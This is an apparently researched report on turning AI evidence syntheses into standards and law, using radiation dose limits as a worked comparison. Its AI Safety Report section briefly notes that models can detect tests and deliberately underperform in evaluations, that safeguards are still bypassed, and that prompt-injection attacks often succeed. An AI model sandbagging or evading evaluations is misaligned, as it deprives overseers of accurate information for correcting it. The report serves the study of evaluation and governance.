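# How scientific assessments of AI become technical standards and policy

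## What evidence syntheses and technical standards are, and the steps between them

Scientific assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) gather published research on what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, and judge how reliable that research is. Governments read these assessments, but nobody is obliged to act on them. Obligations come from technical standards, codes of practice and statutes, which different people write under different procedures, often years later. Many people work on a finding such as "users can bypass the safeguards on current models" before it becomes a clause that an engineer must satisfy and an inspector can check.

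### The documents

An evidence synthesis is a document that gathers and weighs existing studies on a question and reports no new experiments. The most established form is the systematic review in medicine, in which reviewers search for all the relevant studies by stated rules. Weighing the studies matters as much as finding them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the side effects of treatments, warns against taking a report of "no serious adverse effects" at face value. Reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Anyone summarising tests of AI models has to ask similar questions.

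The usual definition of a standard comes from a vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2004). It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. An older definition, from ISO (1976), included science as only one of several inputs, basing standards on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience" and on the general approval of all the interests affected.

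According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), "shall" in a standard marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. A firm must meet every applicable requirement before it can claim conformity. A guideline consists of recommendations, which a firm may depart from. The term "code of practice" is less precise. In 1976, ISO used it for one form of technical specification. In the EU's AI Act, it means a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose AI (models able to perform a wide variety of tasks) can use to show compliance until European standards exist.

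ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" and sorts it by who does it: the supplier (first party), someone with a user's interest, such as a buyer (second party), or a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest (third party). An outside consultant who works on the supplier's behalf and under its control still counts as first party. So an AI company that tests its own model before release is doing a first-party assessment, even if it hires contractors to run the tests.

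### From study to requirement

In outline, the process has eight steps. Researchers publish primary studies, and a panel or review team synthesises them. Someone chooses a measurement method, and someone chooses an acceptable level. A committee drafts requirements, an authorised organisation adopts them, assessors check products or firms against them, and the committee eventually revises the text.

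In practice, the process can skip steps or return to earlier ones. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, three AI governance researchers, describe the common American sequence, which includes no formal evidence synthesis: safety experts in industry converge on good practice, private standards bodies turn some of it into standards, and some of those standards become part of the law.

The choice of method and the choice of level are easy to run together. Biometric log-in, by fingerprint or face, shows them apart, because different organisations make them. ISO/IEC (2021), in the testing standard ISO/IEC 19795-1, lays down how to measure the false reject rate, the share of genuine users whom a device turns away. Failed scans count as rejections along with failed matches, so for a single attempt

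false reject rate = A + N × (1 − A)

where A is the share of attempts that yield no usable scan and N is the share of the remaining attempts in which the software fails to recognise the right person. Testers must report the result together with the rate at which impostors get in at the same setting, since a looser setting lowers one rate and raises the other. The clauses on these measures contain no pass mark. For that one has to look to a certification programme. The revision history in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023), the rules of an industry body for log-in technology, records a false reject requirement of 3% in a draft of April 2017.

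The choice of method can also determine whether a device passes. Suppose a device gets no usable scan in 1.5% of attempts and fails to match 2% of the rest. The formula counts both kinds of failure, so the false reject rate is 3.47%, which exceeds a 3% limit. Without the failed scans, the rate is 2% and the device passes.

Both choices are harder for AI. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, so Bisconti and Galisai propose that a test should count as repeatable if the properties it measures stay stable under controlled variation, even if the outputs differ. A standard test also has to be precise enough for independent laboratories to get similar results, yet flexible enough to remain usable as new techniques and new kinds of attack appear. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard cannot set one level for every sector, because a miss rate that is tolerable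 in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool for medical diagnosis. The levels would have to come from sector standards, although a general standard can still set the test methods.

The later steps take time. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi draw on interviews with 50 AI standards experts and report that ISO takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard. Developers keep updating their models throughout, so a certificate may lose its value soon after it is issued. A workable standard therefore has to state which changes to a system require a new assessment.

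### Why a finding does not yield a requirement

Suppose every study agrees that a hiring model shortlists 30% of male applicants and 23% of female applicants. The ratio is about 0.77, and under the American "four-fifths rule" a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. One of the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that deploying a standard that follows this rule would be illegal under the United Kingdom's equality laws. The measurement is the same in both countries, so further study of the model would not show which rule to adopt. Standards committees can avoid the choice by narrowing the subject. An ISO/IEC technical report on bias, for example, treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal directly with fairness.

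Even findings that come close to dictating a rule depend on a value judgment. If a chemical did no harm below a certain dose and killed above it, few people would dispute roughly where the limit belongs. That limit would still rest on the premise that people ought not to be poisoned, which is so widely shared that it usually goes unstated. It would also include a safety margin, about which people do argue. With AI, people disagree about the value judgment itself, which is how much delay is worth how much risk. The evidence is also often thin, so governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

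### A worked example: 299 trials

A tester wants to show that an AI system fails on fewer than 1 task in 100. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the system would get through one trial with probability 0.99, and through n independent trials with probability 0.99 to the power n. The tester needs the smallest n that brings this figure below 5%:

- 0.99 to the power 298 = 0.05004
- 0.99 to the power 299 = 0.04954

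So the test requires 299 trials without a failure. A system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass less than one time in twenty, which is all that "95% confidence" means here. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same figure for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Medicine has a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the upper 95% limit on the risk at about 3/n after n patients without an event. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators call for this rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials. The biometric testing standard puts the rule in an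 informative annex, outside the requirements, according to the contents list published by DIN, the German standards institute.

The 1% tolerated failure rate and the 95% confidence level are choices that the evidence does not settle. At 95% confidence, a tester needs 2,995 clean trials if the tolerated rate is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. At 99% confidence, a tolerated rate of 1% requires 459 clean trials. Kaur shows another way to set a threshold. For example, a regulator might think that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and start with even odds that the model is unsafe. That regulator should want evidence strong enough to shift the odds a hundredfold. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 clean trials. The arithmetic is exact, but the factor of a hundred is a judgement about how bad each mistake is, and another regulator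 could reasonably choose a different number.

The rule for stopping matters too. A plan that tolerates one failure needs 473 trials for the same 95% confidence. Suppose a tester plans 299 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, continues to 473 and passes the system if there is no second failure. A system with a 1% failure rate would then pass about 7.6% of the time, although either plan alone would keep that below 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds a related quantity, the chance that the next task brings a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and the bound stays valid whenever the tester chooses to stop. The tester still chooses the tolerance and the error probability.

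The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Test prompts often are not, because their writers produce them in families from a few templates. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, Kaur's correction reduces 299 prompts to the equivalent of about 88. A run with no failures then supports a limit of roughly 3.4% rather than 1%.

The test must also resemble actual use. If testers draw their tasks from one population and users bring tasks from another, a test without failures places no limit on failures in use unless somebody can justify an assumption that links the two. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely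 the test prompts resemble what real attackers type. Li and colleagues can correct for a mismatch when it is known. More trials of the same kind would not solve the problem of an unknown mismatch, or of a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO standards are voluntary, and any force they have comes from a decision by someone other than ISO. ISO does not even allow its drafters to write a clause requiring compliance with the law.

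The most direct route is citation in law. American lawmakers often incorporate an existing private standard by reference, whereas the EU tends to pass a law in general terms first and then ask standards bodies for the detail. According to Bisconti and Galisai, the finished standard gains legal effect when it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a firm following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

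Lawmakers who incorporate standards into law save effort and borrow expertise they lack. They also hand part of their work to private bodies where industry employees are heavily represented, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. Many standards cost hundreds of dollars to read, though those incorporated into US regulations are free to view.

Purchasing can make a standard binding without legislation. A government department or a company writes the standard into its tender, and the supplier that signs the contract must then follow it. ISO/IEC lists central government procurement organisations among its examples of second-party assessors, so the buyer may also check compliance itself. A dominant buyer can lead a whole supply chain to adopt a standard. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for general-purpose AI, because the customers are spread over many sectors and few have much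 power over a handful of large developers. Trade law adds weaker pressure through a World Trade Organization agreement that encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions.

Courts and regulators can also give weight to a standard after the fact. In a negligence case, a court may treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, but is not bound by it. O'Keefe and colleagues, writing while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, noted that the US Federal Trade Commission had repeatedly implied that following independent AI standards might help to show compliance with the laws the agency enforces, or that those laws might even require doing so.

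### Who stands in between

Four kinds of body are mainly responsible for turning scientific evidence into standards and policy. Assessment panels are groups of researchers, usually appointed by governments or international organisations, who write syntheses but generally do not recommend requirements. Government institutes, including the AI safety institutes in several countries, run their own tests and publish methods that others can copy. Standards committees are made up of national delegations, drawn largely from industry, and work by consensus; the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries. Expert drafting groups form to write a single text, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and can move faster because they do not follow a standards body's procedure.

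The division of work among standards committees, institutes and industry consortia is unsettled. Roberts and Ziosi argue that the committees should keep to well-established matters and leave the details of testing advanced models to the institutes and consortia, but they found that the links between the committees and the institutes were weak.

Chains can be compared by asking the same five questions of each, whether they end in a radiation dose limit or a rule for AI models. What evidence went in? Who translated it into requirements? How long did that take? What legal force does the result have, and how does it get that force? What rule, if any, requires someone to revise the result when the evidence changes?

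## Radiation dose limits: a complete chain from evidence to standard

Most countries limit the dose of ionising radiation (X-rays, gamma rays and fast particles) that an employer may let a worker receive. Researchers have followed survivors of the atomic bombs since 1950 to learn how much cancer such doses cause. Four kinds of organisation together turn the findings into law.

### Who does what

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviews the published research, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate, but does not set limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that a congress of radiologists created in 1928, recommends limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issues the Basic Safety Standards, which other international organisations co-sponsor.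 National governments write the limits into law.

ICRP has no power over anyone and does not try to draft regulations. Its influence comes partly from the IAEA's governing body, which decided that the Basic Safety Standards must take ICRP's recommendations into account. According to ICRP's 2007 recommendations, its 1977 advice led to the IAEA standards of 1982, and its 1990 advice led to those of 1996. When it consulted on the 2007 text, ICRP reported that nearly all countries had put its 1990 limits into national law.

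Assessing and recommending overlap in practice. ICRP draws heavily on UNSCEAR's reviews, but it chooses its own risk estimate, which requires choosing among several plausible models.

All these bodies work in the same unit. Some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy, and some organs are more prone to cancer. So physicists take the energy that each organ absorbs per kilogram, weight it for the type of radiation and for the organ, and add up the results:

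effective dose = sum over organs of (organ weight × radiation weight × absorbed dose)

The organ weights add up to 1, and the result is in sieverts (Sv) or millisieverts (mSv). For scale, the average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year, half from natural sources and half from medical imaging, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025).

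### From 50 to 20 millisieverts a year

ICRP's first recommendations, in 1928, restricted the hours that medical staff worked with radiation. ICRP later estimated that staff who followed them could still have received about 1,000 mSv a year. By 1956 it had lowered its recommended limit to 50 mSv a year, and it kept that limit until 1990.

New evidence from the atomic bomb survivors prompted the next change. In 1986, American and Japanese scientists issued new estimates of the doses the survivors had received. The excess of cancer deaths was also still rising as the survivors aged, largely among those exposed as children. ICRP had to project how many more deaths would follow. In an additive model, radiation adds a roughly constant number of deaths a year, while in a multiplicative model it multiplies a person's ordinary cancer risk, which rises with age. The multiplicative model predicts about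 twice as many deaths, and ICRP concluded that the additive model no longer fitted most of the observations.

ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* estimated that a working life at 50 mSv a year carried an 8.6% chance of fatal cancer, compared with 2.9% based on the data available in 1977. In November 1990 ICRP therefore recommended a limit of 100 mSv over five years, an average of 20 mSv a year, with no single year above 50 mSv.

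The IAEA adopted the new limit in 1996. The European Union adopted it the same year in Directive 96/29/Euratom, which gave member states until May 2000 to change their laws.

The United States never adopted ICRP's lower limit for workers. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had spent the 1980s writing ICRP's 1977 recommendations into its rules, and it issued the revised rules in May 1991, half a year after ICRP had replaced those recommendations. The NRC adopted ICRP's lower limit for the public but declined the one for workers on the basis of its own regulatory experience. Its staff began another update in 2002, but in 2012 the commissioners refused to let them build a case for a lower worker limit. A call for comments in 2014 brought 90 individual replies and about 3,000 form letters. Most of the comments opposed the revision, largely because the commenters doubted that the safety benefit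 was worth the cost. The agency dropped the project in 2016, and the American limit for workers in 2026 is still 50 mSv a year.

### How ICRP decided that the risk was tolerable

A worker who receives 20 mSv in every year from age 18 to 65 accumulates

20 mSv × 47 years = 940 mSv, or 0.94 Sv

ICRP's 1990 estimate for adult workers was a 4% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so the lifetime risk is

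0.94 Sv × 4% per Sv ≈ 3.8%

ICRP's own age-by-age calculation gives 3.6%, or about one worker in 28. Workers who die this way lose an average of 13 years of life.

ICRP did not call this safe. It sorted exposures into "unacceptable", "tolerable" (unwelcome, but people can reasonably put up with them) and "acceptable" (no further improvement needed), and placed the dose limit at the border between unacceptable and tolerable. To find that border, it worked out the consequences of four possible limits:

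| Dose received every working year | 10 mSv | 20 mSv | 30 mSv | 50 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal cancer from the work | 1.8% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Same, plus weighted non-fatal cancers and hereditary harm | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% | 12% |
| Average loss of life expectancy at age 18 | 0.2 years | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 1.1 years |

ICRP rejected 50 mSv because many people would find a risk above 8% excessive, especially in occupations "of recent origin" that ought to set an example. It then judged that nobody should receive more than about 1 Sv in a working life, or roughly 20 mSv a year. ICRP gave no separate argument against 30 mSv in the passage that sets the limit, so that passage does not explain why a 5.3% risk would be too high when 3.6% is not. ICRP acknowledged that its approach was "inevitably subjective" and that other societies might judge differently.

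The judgement also depended on few workers ever coming near the limit. ICRP's system requires that even doses below the limit be kept "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In 2007 ICRP put the average dose in certain types of work at up to about 5 mSv a year. Receiving 5 mSv a year for 47 years gives a risk of just under 1%.

In 1977 ICRP had tried a seemingly more objective method, comparing the cancer risk with the rate of fatal accidents in safe industries. It dropped this method in 1990, partly because industrial safety differs between countries and changes over time, and partly because it saw little reason to believe society expects the same safety in every industry. The NRC used the same kind of comparison for its 1991 limit. Both bodies had access to the survivor data by then, so much of the gap between 20 and 50 mSv comes from how they judged the risk.

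New estimates do not always change the limit. In 2007 ICRP lowered its figure for total harm to adult workers from 5.6% to 4.2% per sievert. Half of the drop came from a lower estimate of hereditary harm. ICRP left the limit unchanged because it thought the difference too small to matter given the uncertainties. It reviews new data regularly, but believes that frequent changes to its recommendations would only cause confusion.

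### The lens of the eye

Radiation can also cause cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. ICRP treats cataract as an injury with a threshold, defined as the dose that injures about 1% of people. IRPA (2013), the international association of radiation protection professionals, gives the older thresholds as 5 gray for a single exposure and more than 8 gray for exposure spread over many small doses. The gray measures absorbed energy, and for X-rays and gamma rays one gray equals one sievert. Given those thresholds, a lens limit of 150 mSv a year looked adequate, because a 47-year career at the limit adds up to about 7 Sv.

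Some late injuries become more common the longer researchers follow the people exposed, so a short study can put the threshold too high. In its review of the evidence, ICRP treated very long follow-up, such as 40 to 50 years for the bomb survivors, as the most relevant for workers. In 2007 ICRP knew that new data on the eye were coming, but it kept the limit at 150 mSv and gave the question to a task group. In a statement in April 2011, it lowered the threshold to 0.5 gray and recommended a limit of 20 mSv a year, again averaged over five years with no year above 50. ICRP (2011) released the statement while it was still dealing with consultation comments on the evidence report behind it.

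This limit also contains a value judgement, although the threshold makes it less obvious. If doses to the lens add up over the years, a worker exposed at the old limit passes the threshold of 0.5 gray in the fourth year. A worker exposed at the new limit reaches it after 25 years and receives 0.94 gray over a full career, nearly twice the threshold. The lower limit therefore protects a worker's sight for a whole career only if actual doses stay well below it.

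The IAEA included the new limit in its revised standards of 2014, and the EU included it in Directive 2013/59/Euratom, which member states had to apply by February 2018. In Japan, the government's Radiation Council recommended a change in March 2018 and the law changed in 2021, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

| | Whole-body limit for workers | Eye-lens limit for workers |
|---|---|---|
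| Evidence | New survivor doses, 1986 | New data under review from 2007 |
| ICRP recommendation | 1990 | 2011 |
| IAEA standard | 1996, 6 years later | 2014, 3 years later |
| EU directive | 1996, 6 years later | 2013, 2 to 3 years later |
| Deadline for EU member states | 2000, nearly 10 years later | 2018, nearly 7 years later |
| US limit in 2026 | Still 50 mSv a year | Still 150 mSv a year |

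The NRC accepts that cataracts may form at lower doses than people once thought, but regards the findings as preliminary. It also notes that 150 mSv is less than half of ICRP's new threshold. But 150 mSv is one year's dose, and a worker can reach the threshold over several years. In 2016 the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, an American advisory body, recommended a lens limit of 50 mSv a year. The NRC describes this as in line with ICRP, although ICRP allows 50 mSv in a single year only if the average is no more than 20 mSv a year.

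### The dispute over low doses

The cancer calculations above multiply the dose by a constant risk per sievert. This follows the linear no-threshold model, or LNT, under which every extra millisievert adds the same small risk, however low the total dose. Nobody has been able to confirm this model at the doses most workers receive.

Low doses of radiation raise cancer risk too little to detect without very large studies. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. At ICRP's whole-population risk of 5% per sievert, a dose of 100 mSv would raise that share to 20.5%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions (5% significance, 80% power), researchers would need about 100,000 exposed people and as many unexposed ones to detect the difference. At 10 mSv they would need about 10 million in each group, and small differences in smoking or diet between the groups could outweigh the effect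 of the radiation.

ICRP's case for the model rests mainly on biology. Radiation can break both strands of DNA in complicated ways that cells struggle to repair, which makes a proportional rise in cancer plausible even at low doses. ICRP also argued in 1990 that the true shape of the dose-response curve matters less than it seems, because a worker's dose adds to the natural dose everyone receives, and a straight line is a good approximation to a short stretch of a curve. This argument supports a straight line but doesn't establish its slope, which ICRP conceded still depends on the curve's shape. If the true curve is nearly flat at natural dose levels, the line will be nearly flat too.

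The French Academies argued in 2005 for a practical threshold. More recently, as Reason reports, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the literature and concluded that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people receive the dose slowly. They proposed limits of 50 mSv a year for workers and 5 mSv a year for the public. The lack of significant results is weak evidence by itself, since most studies would be too small to detect the effect even if the linear model were exactly right. The researchers' other argument, that cells repair the damage from low doses, is stronger. ICRP accepts part of this argument, so it halves the risk seen at high doses before applying it to low ones. In 1990 it admitted that the factor of two was "somewhat arbitrary". A committee of the US National Academies later chose 1.5, which would raise the 1990 figure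 for workers from 4% to about 5.3% per sievert.

In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to abandon the linear model, partly on the ground that low doses are good for people. The petitioners wanted to double the worker limit to 100 mSv and allow the public the same dose. The NRC refused in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, which the order said "lack sound scientific basis", as the American Institute of Physics reported.

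The NRC responded in July 2026. It proposed to keep the dose limits and the linear model because it had found no agreed alternative ready for regulatory use. It cited a 2020 analysis that put any threshold at no more than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for American workers. It proposed to remove ALARA and instead require licensees to take progressively stronger measures as doses rose towards the limits.

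Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports arguments for and against dropping ALARA. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compares ALARA to a speed limit with a second rule that motorists must drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to maintain practices that protect people. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and the change could take effect early in 2027.

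ICRP considered even 20 mSv a year "only just tolerable" and relied on the duty to reduce doses to keep most workers far below that. Without ALARA, American law would rely more heavily on a limit of 50 mSv, which ICRP rejected in 1990. Doses would not necessarily rise, because the new graded measures may hold them down and employers have a financial reason to limit them. Work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, as KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice* (2026) notes.

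### What made the chain work, and what AI lacks

A given dose of radiation does the same damage today as it did in 1945, so ICRP can use the survivors' records to protect a technician hired this year. When a country takes ten years to change its law, workers spend those years under a limit that is too high, but the new limit is still correct when it takes effect. AI lacks this stability, because a test result for one model may be of little use in assessing its successor a few months later.

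Regulators can use the sievert to add up doses from different sources and compare the total with one limit. About half a century passed between the first unit, the roentgen, in 1928 and a single weighted dose for the whole body in 1977. The sievert also reflects value judgements, because its organ weights depend on how heavily ICRP counts a non-fatal cancer against a death. AI researchers can measure specific behaviours, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests, but they have no unit they can add up across systems and kinds of harm. They could agree on measures for single, well-defined hazards much sooner than on a general measure.

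Both revisions depended on long-term cohorts because the injuries took decades to appear. By 1997 researchers had followed cancer deaths among the bomb survivors for 47 years. Nobody has a comparable record for AI. Researchers could start one for harms to individual users, although the products would change during the study. They have no cohort to follow for a severe accident that has never happened.

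The IAEA must take ICRP's advice into account whether or not these conditions hold, and governments could place a similar obligation on the bodies that write AI standards. Such an obligation achieves little when a national regulator declines to follow the advice, as the American dose limits show.

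## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report surveys published research on general-purpose AI and its risks. It appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. It is roughly comparable to UNSCEAR's reviews of radiation research, which ICRP turns into recommended limits for radiation protection. No body yet turns the report's findings into recommended limits for AI.

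The International AI Safety Report originated at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI.

### Who writes it and who has the last word

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a writing team of over 30 people, mostly from universities and non-profit research groups. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society organisations. The 18 companies that commented on the second edition include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers use the comments "where appropriate", at their own discretion.

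Governments contribute to the report through the panel. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Members give only technical feedback. The writers have full discretion over the text and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it, so a government that dislikes a finding can argue against it but cannot remove it.

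This arrangement saves a lot of time because delegations don't have to approve each sentence before publication. It also means that no government has committed itself to the findings. According to the disclaimer at the front, the text need not reflect the views of the governments that supported it. Nobody is required to take the report into account, whereas the IAEA must do so with ICRP's advice.

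The UK government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Staff at Mila, the Montreal institute where Bengio is scientific adviser, share the work.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but it sometimes comes close to giving advice. For example, Bengio and colleagues call it "essential" to plan for several rates of AI progress and write that regulators "will therefore need to consider" frameworks that can adapt. Regulators can learn from such passages what kind of rule might last, but not what it should require.

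### Two editions and two updates

The January 2025 edition drew on 100 experts. Its subjects included environmental impact, copyright infringement, loss of privacy, manipulation of public opinion, and biological and chemical attacks (Ali, 2025, *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*).

Within months the writers decided that one report a year could not keep up with the field, as *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explains. They published a first "key update", on capabilities and their implications for risk, on 15 October 2025, and a second, on technical safeguards and risk management, on 25 November. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 and appears to be the latest publication as of early December 2026. If so, the gap since then is already longer than the nine months between the first edition and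 its first update.

The 2026 edition narrows its scope to "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues reason that careful analysis is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest, and that other assessments cover the rest. The 2026 edition will therefore be much more useful to a committee working on cyberattacks or biological weapons than to one drafting a standard on bias.

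The International AI Safety Report and the EU's AI Act define "systemic risks" differently. In the report, the term covers the effects of AI spreading through society, such as job losses. In the Act, it means risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, which would include a biological attack. A drafter who copied the report's findings on "systemic risks" into European rules would therefore be using findings about the wrong risks.

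### The evidence dilemma

General-purpose AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench a rule that is ineffective or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma and present the whole report as a way to ease it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described much the same problem in July 2026.

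Thresholds for training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, show how acting early can go wrong. Some current rules use these thresholds to decide which models need extra precautions. Training compute was a better guide to a model's capability when lawmakers set them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it calculate for longer each time it answers, so it can become more capable without crossing a threshold.

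Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes. Researchers do not understand AI models well enough to predict what a new one will do or explain why it produces a given output. Developers also know things outsiders do not, such as what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests. Competition between companies and the slow pace of legislation make the dilemma worse, even where evidence exists.

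Of the two causes, governments can more easily address developers' secrecy, because a law can make a developer disclose its test results but can't make researchers understand neural networks sooner. China, the EU and the United States have all called for or begun to introduce measures of this kind, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These measures partly resolve the dilemma, because they produce evidence without committing a government to a view of how large the risk is. However, Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, including the security of their models.

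### What the 2026 edition offers the writers of standards

AI standards need test methods that give meaningful results, and the 2026 edition is most pessimistic about these methods. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Multiple-choice tests let models find the right answer by shortcuts. Test questions leak into training data, and most developers neither track nor disclose this. Some models can now detect when they are being tested. Experiments have also shown that models can do worse in an evaluation than they would elsewhere.

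A certifier who relies on standard benchmarks can also miss a dangerous change to a model. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks.

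Red-teaming can catch problems that fixed tests miss, because the testers adapt their attacks to the system. This also makes the results hard to reproduce, since they depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it runs and which tools the model can use. A team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, especially if it had little time or limited access to the model.

Safeguards have improved, but attackers still bypass them. Most developers use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to resist the attacks. They can only train against failures they have already found, so attackers look for new ones. One crowd-sourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Removing hazardous material from the training data shows more promise, though it seems to work better for a broad field of knowledge than for a narrow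 behaviour. Mathematical proofs that a model is safe would be stronger than any test, but nobody can yet construct them for large models.

The International AI Safety Report states that developers often combine several imperfect safeguards, so that one can stop what another misses. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 1 in 1,000. They may miss more in practice, because a phrasing that fools one filter may well fool the next.

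The edition's data on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read, show how much depends on the way a test is set up. The success rate of such attacks fell for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but it remained relatively high. The figures give the share of attacks that succeed within ten attempts. If a single attempt worked 5% of the time, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed

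1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

of the time. The same model could therefore look fairly safe or quite unsafe, depending on how many attempts the test allows.

The edition contains little that a committee could copy into a standard. It lists dozens of risk management practices, from bug bounties to safety cases, but does not rank them. Bengio and colleagues note that the safety frameworks AI companies publish generally lack explicit numerical risk thresholds of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, and that they do not fully match international risk management standards. There are no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks. When a developer judges before a release that the remaining risk is acceptable, there is also no established way to check that judgement.

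Some of the edition's findings can be turned into a list of decisions that a standards committee would still have to make:

| Finding in the 2026 edition | What a requirement would still have to settle |
|---|---|
| Attacks on safeguards still often succeed | How many attempts testers get, and what success rate to tolerate |
| Models may underperform in tests | How testers show that they drew out the model's full ability |
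| Red-team results vary with the team and its access | Who may test, for how long and with what access |
| Company frameworks lack numerical thresholds | A threshold, and somebody with the authority to set it |

More research would help with the first three rows. The fourth requires a judgement about tolerable risk, like the one ICRP made when it chose 20 millisieverts.

Bengio and colleagues find little basic evidence on how severe or common the emerging risks are, how well safeguards work in everyday use, or whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. One study found that companies had fulfilled earlier commitments unevenly. Without such evidence, a committee can require a firm to adopt a practice but cannot tell how much harm the practice prevents.

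### How quickly the half-hour finding aged

The key developments listed at the front of the 2026 edition include the finding that AI agents can reliably (80% of the time) complete some programming tasks that would take a human about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The finding is based on work by METR, a research group that tests AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

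success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This h is the agent's "50% time horizon". Setting the success rate to 80% gives a shorter horizon, h ÷ 4^(1/b). The horizon measures how hard a task is. It does not measure how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

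The gap between the two horizons depends on b, which differs from model to model. In the 2026 edition, the 50% horizon is just over two hours and the 80% horizon about 25 minutes, a ratio of roughly 5. In the first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the two figures were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, a ratio of nearly 14. One horizon therefore cannot stand in for the other, and a fair comparison has to stay within a column:

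| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 edition, evidence up to November 2025 | Just over 2 hours | 25 to 30 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 12 hours | About 1 hour |
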